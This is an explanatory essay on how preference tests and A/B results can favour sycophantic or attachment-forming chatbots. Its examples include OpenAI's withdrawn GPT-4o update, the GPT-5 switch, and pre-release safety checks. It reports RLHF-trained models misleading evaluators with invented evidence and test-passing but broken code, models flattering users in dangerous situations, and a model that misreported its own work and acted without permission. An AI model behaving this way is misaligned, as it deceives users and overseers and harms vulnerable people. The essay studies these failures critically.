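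At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, although their wage was fixed and the extra time was unpaid. In a separate group of people who had talked to a model only once, the odds were half as high. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, so longer exposure may not fully explain the difference. Warm models as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, but they did make people 5.8 points more likely to intend to seek AI companionship in future. A month of conversation with warm models brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

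For 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased while enjoyment of the model decreased. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm model also discussed personal matters. They counted any increase or decrease, however slight, so the 23% includes some people whose feelings hardly changed and isn't a rate of addiction.

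These findings complicate the advice to run longer tests. Suppose a developer compares a warm model with a cold one for three months. If users rate their enjoyment, the warm model's lead will shrink, and the developer will learn that the first week was misleading. If the developer measures return visits instead, the lead could grow as people become attached, even if they enjoy the conversations less. The longer test would be more misleading than a short test of enjoyment, and its length would make the result more convincing.

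Kirk and colleagues paid people to come back, so they couldn't observe whether attachment would have brought them back unpaid. It is still plausible enough that it would that developers should design long tests to track enjoyment, helpfulness and return visits in the same people. If visits rise while enjoyment falls, the visits alone are poor evidence that the new model is better, and an even worse reason to train for retention.

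### Personalised models over several days

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a model that adapts to its user has a lasting advantage. For five consecutive days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model for 15–20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a description of the user based on a long survey, and a control group's received neither.

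All three groups rated their model as more competent and useful as the days went by, and felt closer to it. Personalisation did not significantly affect any of these ratings or how fast they rose, although participants clearly noticed it. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to repeated exposure, which is reasonable, but the topic also changed each day. The analysis also excludes the participants who did not complete all five days, about 10% of those who started, and they may have been the least impressed.

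After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the model's advice than the control group. For the survey group, the gap had roughly halved by the end of the week. The researchers suggest that people may at first find it intrusive when a model seems to know about their lives. But the group with conversation summaries showed a similar dip on the first day, when there were no earlier conversations to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that this group differed from the control group at that point only in the instructions given to the model, so those instructions could explain some or all of the dip in both groups.

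Neither of the two longitudinal studies found that memory changed how much people liked a model. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, access to earlier conversations didn't affect how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. *MemUse* (2026) also found no effect on satisfaction, though with 29 users it could easily have missed a modest one. People did prefer a personalised model to an untuned one in PRISM-X, a side-by-side experiment by Kirk and colleagues. The personalised model had learned from their past ratings rather than just reading notes about them, so the technique may explain the difference. The side-by-side format may also have made personalisation easier to notice.

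Closeness rose over five days in one study and fell over four weeks in the other. Both results may be right, because the measurements barely overlap. The month-long study first measured feeling understood on the Friday of week one, which corresponds to the last session of the five-day study. Closeness could rise in the first few days and then decline, in which case a one-week test would show the opposite of the later trend.

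### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. That August, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The protests resumed in early 2026, when the company announced further steps to retire the model.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used language models to classify posts from 20 Reddit forums and compared equal periods before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. The share of negative posts about OpenAI had been rising for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, or about 1.5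 points over three months.

One explanation is habit, since people had built GPT-4o into their work, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found many complaints about broken writing and coding routines. If habit were the main cause, the complaints should have faded as users adapted. They did decrease after the release of GPT-5.1 in November, but that was a different model, so users may have adjusted or OpenAI may have fixed what they disliked. The renewed protests six months after the switch are harder to explain by habit alone.

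Attachment was clearly part of the reason some users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of a personal bond, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Such reactions are less surprising given that attachment grew in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. But most of the posts showed no sign of a bond, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't representative of ChatGPT's users.

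GPT-5 may also have been worse at things people valued. Users described it as inconsistent, cold and less creative. Coldness can be tested, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes that complaint, as its title indicates. People may have noticed some other change and called it a loss of empathy. Complaints about creativity or reasoning need separate tests, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at one person's favourite task.

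Protesters also objected that OpenAI had given them no notice and no choice, a complaint that was not about either model's answers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) identifies the handling of the transition as a separate theme. A company could provoke such objections even by abruptly replacing a model with a better one.

All these causes probably contributed, and posts can't show how much each mattered to ordinary users. A holdback would have helped. Suppose OpenAI had randomly kept some established users on GPT-4o for three months and also divided new users between the two models. Judged by users' ratings and completed tasks, each explanation predicts a different pattern:

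| Main cause | Established users, first weeks | Established users, third month | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | GPT-4o ahead | No difference | No difference |
| Attachment | GPT-4o ahead | GPT-4o still ahead, mainly among those who used it for company | Little difference at first |
| Loss of quality | GPT-4o ahead | GPT-4o still ahead | GPT-4o ahead |

ChatGPT had more than enough users for the experiment. In the earlier example, detecting a half-point change in the return rate took about 150,000 users in each group, or 0.02% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. But return visits alone would have been hard to interpret, because new users could also have become attached to GPT-4o during the three months.

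The holdback couldn't have separated the effect of the new model from the effect of having no choice, since everyone moved to GPT-5 would have experienced both. Separating them would have required another random group, with GPT-5 as the default and GPT-4o still in the menu. If most of those users had rarely switched back, but the group had still been nearly as satisfied as the people who stayed on GPT-4o, OpenAI could have avoided much of the protest by keeping the old model available for longer.

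## Checking whether preferred answers are better answers

People can prefer a model for months without noticing that some of its answers are wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge can tell at once whether the reply is clear and friendly, but not whether it is safe to follow. Running a larger or longer test doesn't solve this, because mistakes that readers can't see don't affect their votes.

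Readers react to faults they can see. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Training on approval

If a developer uses such judgments as a reward, the model may learn to give answers that seem right, whether or not they are. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and compared each with its version from before this training.

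For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was correct, after reading the model's choice and its argument. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers were correct. They paid more for correct judgments, showed each evaluator each question only once, and didn't reveal which version had answered it.

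| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of answers that evaluators judged correct. The share that was actually correct barely rose in any of the three cases. In the second case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

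After training, the passage model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

The models were small even for 2024, and the programming reward was crude, because a program only had to pass the two simplest tests. Developers can now reward code using much more thorough tests. But Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models did get better at the task, while their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore probably caused the problem, which could recur wherever developers have no better check than human approval.

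Mistaken judges can also mark down the better chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. One participant who had a mistaken theory about why a model was failing rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had given a different explanation. Another did badly with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions.

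### Seeding a test with known answers

To find out whether a preference follows correctness, a developer can include questions whose answers are known:

1. Collect questions with settled answers on topics that users ask about, including some that the models tend to get wrong.
2. Get both models' answers and have experts mark each one as right or wrong before anyone votes.
3. Mix these pairs into the ordinary comparisons, with the same blinding and time limits, so that judges don't know which ones are checks.
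4. Report the votes separately according to which answers were correct.

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 such questions to a test. The old and new models each answer 700 correctly, but they don't get all the same questions right.

| Which answers are correct? | Questions | Votes for the new model | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| Only the new model's | 100 | 80 | 80% |
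| Only the old model's | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Neither | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Total | 1,000 | 610 | 61% |

The new model has a win rate of 61%, though it is no more accurate than the old one. Most of its lead comes from questions that both models answered correctly, where people may have had a good reason for their choice, such as a clearer explanation. It is more worrying that people were also much more likely to choose the new model's wrong answers. Each model gave 300 wrong answers, and people chose 170 of the new model's (57%) but only 90 of the old model's (30%).

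The developer should put error bars on these figures too. On the 100 questions that only the old model answered correctly, the 95% interval for the new model's win rate runs from about 30% to 50%. The measured difference in accuracy is zero, give or take 2.8 percentage points, so the new model could still be slightly less accurate. More questions on which the models disagree would help.

A developer can't insert test questions into a real user's conversation, so seeding them works best with paid raters. For live traffic, experts can check a random sample of the answers that users rated. The test questions should also stay private, since a model that has seen them in training will look more accurate than it is.

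Many requests for advice have no settled answer, but a developer can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used 1,591 pairs of stories in which each party to a quarrel gave their own side. In 25% of the quarrels, a standard OpenAI model sided with the storyteller in both versions. When the researchers instructed it to be strongly sycophantic, that rose to 63%. Such a model may please each user, but neither can learn much from its verdict about who was at fault.

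### How much people like agreement

The best-known experiment on this question is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet according to the study's 2025 preprint, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again.

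The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to the preprint, the researchers told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would give such an adviser a lower rating regardless of the facts, and nobody had established who was at fault in these quarrels. The experiment therefore shows that people preferred approval to condemnation, which is less surprising than preferring approval to balanced advice.

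In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each had short conversations with three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice.

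In another of their experiments, people rated a sycophantic model well above a neutral one for emotional support, but about the same for information and practical advice. A single question about which answer is better would have mixed these judgments, so developers could ask about emotional support separately from information and advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The sycophantic model's users found their conversations more helpful than the neutral model's users did and felt increasingly understood. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, by contrast, warm models became less appealing over time. The sycophantic model's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contacts, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an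 exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating.

More flattery doesn't always make people more satisfied. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions. The "objective" version, told to put accuracy before agreement, did best on a separate test in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. It ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the standard version, which had no special instructions, and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. People rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, below the standard version's 4.41. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the standard one.

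Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so we can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. They also note that they measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions of the model to improve their emails, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

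In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants rated a model as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version when it had stronger instructions to flatter them. There was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a model. The standard model offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

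All these results make sense if current models are already about as agreeable as most people want. In that case, a side-by-side test won't reveal sycophancy that a new build shares with the current model, because the sycophancy gives neither one an advantage. A build that corrects the sycophancy may well lose the vote.

### Agreement in the votes themselves

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in three human preference datasets that developers can use for training. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 answers, the model matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time.

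In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. So when two answers differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. The figure was also about 59% for HH-RLHF, which was collected from paid crowdworkers, and 52% for Community Alignment, which was collected from people in five countries to capture differences in values.

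Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also calculated the gaps for different kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid. Some of these figures may be imprecise, because the paper reports any group with more than 100 comparisons. But the differences between collections suggest that the choice of people, prompts and instructions affects how much flattery a model learns from the votes. A developer can check for this by sorting votes the same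 way before training on them.

### Advice that people liked but that changed little

High ratings for advice don't show that it affected a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some participants discussed the donation with an OpenAI model, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion.

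People rated the quality of the model's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher than that of the human advice, which corresponds to a win rate of about 74% if the ratings follow a normal distribution. They also found the model's advice more sycophantic. In an analysis of the conversations, 87% of the model's conversations affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human ones. However, donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

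The paper's title is too strong in saying that neither kind of advice changed behaviour. From the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference in donations between the model's group and the group without advice runs from about −£10.30 to +£1.10. The advice may have had no effect, or it may have cut donations by a third. There is also no correct amount to give, so unchanged donations wouldn't mean that the advice was bad. The experiment does show that a large lead in ratings can come without any clear change in what people do.

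One likely reason is that the model adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A developer who tested the model only on isolated questions would have expected very different advice.

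### Adjusting for length and style

Many public leaderboards try to separate what an answer says from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the usual method, which adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ratings. With length as the only measure, the probability p that model B beats model A satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = strength of B − strength of A + γz,

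where z is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The division makes 20 words against 40 count as a much bigger difference than 500 against 520. Because each model writes some longer and some shorter answers, the regression can estimate γ by checking whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual.

Suppose B wins 60% of its comparisons with A, and B's answers are always twice as long as A's, so z = 1/3. If γ is 0.9, length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.405 on the left-hand side. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to an estimated win rate of 52.6% for answers of equal length.

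*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar adjustment to a benchmark judged by a model, and the results then agreed better with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that the model judge had overvalued length even more than people do. Arena later added emoji and tone to its own adjustment, after finding that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

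The adjustment can greatly change a ranking. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without the adjustment and first with it, while Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. In the paper's own analysis, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

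Each feature had a modest effect. Using one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, which would turn an even match into a 52.6% win rate. Greater length raised the odds by 8% and a more varied vocabulary by 17%. These estimates depend on which other features the regression includes, because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text.

None of this proves that the adjusted ranking is better. Clear headings help a reader find the relevant step, and a longer answer may include a warning that a short one omits. Li and colleagues point to step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences, adjusts for length, formatting and whether an answer cites its sources. A citation is part of the substance for a doctor who needs to check a claim, so removing its effect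 would penalise the more useful model.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brought their ranking closer to results on capability benchmarks. For the 38 models they could match with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. They recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

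A developer could learn more about whether formatting helps readers from an experiment than from another regression. The developer can keep the words of an answer fixed, remove the formatting for a random half of readers, and give everyone a minute to find a particular fact. If formatting helps them find it, the model deserves some credit for that. The developer can also measure the harm by planting questions with known answers and counting how often readers prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one.

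### Releasing only what passes the test

A developer who never trains on votes may still select for them. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that if a company releases only the updates that pass its A/B tests, and the tests mainly measure whether users return, its models will evolve towards retaining users. An update can pass because it makes the model more helpful, but also because the model now agrees more, ends its answers with a suggestion that prolongs the conversation, or avoids admitting ignorance, which might send the user to a competitor. Companies rarely disclose how they weight each measure, so the premise that retention dominates is a plausible guess.

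Paleka concedes that the pressure is weak. A decision to release or reject an update provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a training run uses scores for a vast number of answers. He doubts that A/B tests have played a major role in shaping models so far.

Even weak pressure toward sycophancy can add up over many releases. Suppose each proposed update randomly changes a model's score on a 100-point sycophancy test, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and these changes have a correlation of 0.3 with the measured changes in retention. If the company releases the half of its updates with the best retention results, each release adds about 0.24 points of sycophancy on average, and 50 releases add 12 points. With a correlation of 0.05, which may be more realistic when retention is hard to measure, 50 releases add only 2 points. Whether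 Paleka's concern matters in practice depends on this correlation, which a company could estimate from its past experiments.

People may return to a tool because it helps them. Conlon and Schwardmann's results support this, since participants were keener to consult the model on decisions where they later found it useful. This explanation is most convincing for work such as programming, where a user soon finds out that the code doesn't run. It is much less convincing when the user never discovers the mistake or returns out of attachment.

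Paleka suggests testing directly whether models try to keep users by means other than helping them. Part of the test could use seeded questions, such as one from a user who needs a feature that the chatbot charges for and a rival offers for free. A good answer would mention the rival.

### Whether to trust users or experts

Users who can't judge whether an answer is correct still know things that experts don't, such as why they asked, what they have already tried and how much detail they can use. They also have to live with the result. These are reasons not to let experts alone decide which answers are best. Wanting to feel understood after a bad day isn't an error that an expert needs to correct, and many participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment seem to have known what they were choosing.

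Experts also often disagree with each other. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would almost certainly change a ranking of 20 models.

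Experts can misjudge the effects of AI on users, too. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers whether talking to the model would push people further towards their initial leanings, and 82.3% said it would. Instead, it drew people's choices closer together and, on questions with a correct answer, made them slightly more accurate on average. A developer who relied on the experts' forecast would have wrongly expected the model to do harm overall.

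The case against trusting users' preferences is strongest when a mistake is hard to see or its harm comes later. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant skills, the source material and a financial incentive to be right, yet they still accepted most of the model's wrong answers about the passages after it was trained. An ordinary user has less time and usually no reason to check. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one, so we can't assume that people recognise flattery and discount it.

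For most products, it makes sense to let users judge tone, length and whether the answer met their need, and to give experts enough time to check facts against evidence. An expert's preference between two correct answers deserves no special weight. Neither group represents people outside the conversation, such as someone the user quarrelled with, who may never get an apology because a chatbot told the user that none was due. To account for that person's interests, a developer would have to measure them separately, for example by asking users a month later whether they had reconciled.

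## Deciding on release when the measures disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well with users in an A/B test but had worried some of the staff who tried it. The company later published a long account of its decision to release the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported much of what that account left out in a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

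### How the update reached users

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which the staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before a launch, OpenAI also runs what its staff call a "vibe check", in which people who know the company's rules for model behaviour talk to the new model and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its members didn't simply dislike friendly models.

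The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the concern never reached the formal review. The difference matters because vague unease is hard to weigh against a good A/B result, but a specific claim that the model flatters people could have been tested before the launch.

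OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Some other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes the chatbot congratulating a user for speaking their truth after the user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

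By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the previous version. The rollback therefore replaced the worst model with one that was still too sycophantic, though less so.

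### How a new reward tipped the balance

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.50 and 0.80. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer still wins, by 0.66 to 0.64. Now suppose another change raises the primary reward for the flattering answer to 0.65. Without the thumbs reward, the frank answer still wins, by 0.70 to 0.65, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. With both changes, the flattering answer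 wins by 0.68 to 0.66, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. According to employees, the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that overusing these choices could make the model unsafe. Early versions that relied heavily on them hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. When a model gains in preference but not in capability, the cause could be flattery or clearer writing, which is a good reason to read the winning answers.

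### What would have caught it

Nothing published suggests that HH's success was a statistical fluke. OpenAI did pick HH from several versions, which tends to inflate the winner's score, but its investigation traced the problem to the training, not the experiment. A larger test would probably have confirmed that users preferred HH, with a narrower interval around the result. Checking the group sizes and logging wouldn't have helped either. The complaints don't contradict the test result, since they came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have still liked the model.

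A longer test is a more plausible remedy, but a three-month test judged by return visits might also have favoured HH. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Although people sometimes tire of a warm model, GG had been in use for about a month without being withdrawn, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the updates that made ChatGPT act like a friend increased its usage.

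OpenAI's written rules told the model not to be sycophantic, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so it had no such measure that could stop the launch. Some of its safety tests could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to follow its overall progress.

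Sycophancy tests already existed outside OpenAI. Anthropic developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions. But these tests might not have caught HH's sycophancy. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, raised this doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), asking what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. A test of whether a model agrees with a user's wrong guess might have missed HH's extravagant praise.

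A better check would have been to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has the candidate write a new one. Another model then looks for unwanted behaviour in the new answers. In April 2025, Model Behavior could have described the excessive praise it had noticed, and a grader could have counted how often it appeared when GG and HH answered the same few thousand conversations. Users noticed the praise almost immediately, so it was probably common enough to show up in a sample of that size.

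Rarer or slower harms are harder to forecast this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 unwanted behaviours. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. One large error was for emotional reliance, which they define as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation.

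| Emotional reliance | Cases per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Previous model, in use | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.4, in use | 32.1 |

The forecast was for a slight fall, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5. A developer who relied only on this forecast would have approved the model. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The method also regenerates only one answer per conversation, whereas dependence may develop over many. However, preliminary trials with several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

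### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only imperfect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. The volunteers should help OpenAI find faults, but people who sign up for early access are a poor sample for estimating how often those faults occur.

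In a brief at the end of July, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update and what threshold the update had to meet.

OpenAI published some figures eight days later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are useful because they don't depend on OpenAI's choice of test prompts. But if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the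 grader detects. The card's section on sycophancy also gives no score that would have stopped the release.

By November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added the promised tests for emotional reliance to its standard safety review, along with tests for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds forecasts from replayed conversations, which predicted about 40% fewer unacceptable answers on mental health and about 40% more disallowed sexual content. OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar" for sexual content, but readers can't check that judgement without knowing how high the bar is.

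The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch comes from September 2026. Early that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced alignment tests that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

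This is a real change from May 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to follow progress. No similar case involving sycophancy has become public. Sycophancy isn't one of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues forecast, though the list includes reinforcing a user's delusions. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT disagreeing with users when it has good reason to. Blocking a sycophantic model may also be harder than blocking a deceptive one. Users who discover that an assistant lied about finishing a task will be annoyed, but many will enjoy flattery, so a company that blocks a sycophantic model has to give up a gain in its main metric.

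### Return visits as a goal

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable, and Bing included sessions per user in its evaluation criterion for much the same reason. But HH, the model that OpenAI had to withdraw, had the better return rate.

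The measure is still important. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with such a target has a reason to interpret an ambiguous safety result leniently. The memo doesn't show that anyone relaxed a safety test, though, and OpenAI could also pursue the goal by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate.

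A model that flatters less may lose some votes. In a comparison by Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of models, people preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with 9% ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives GPT-4o a win rate of 52.5%. Confirming such a small gap takes about 3,500 decisive votes, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery. Still, a developer that sets a limit on sycophancy should expect to lose some comparisons and should decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept.

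### A rule written before the test

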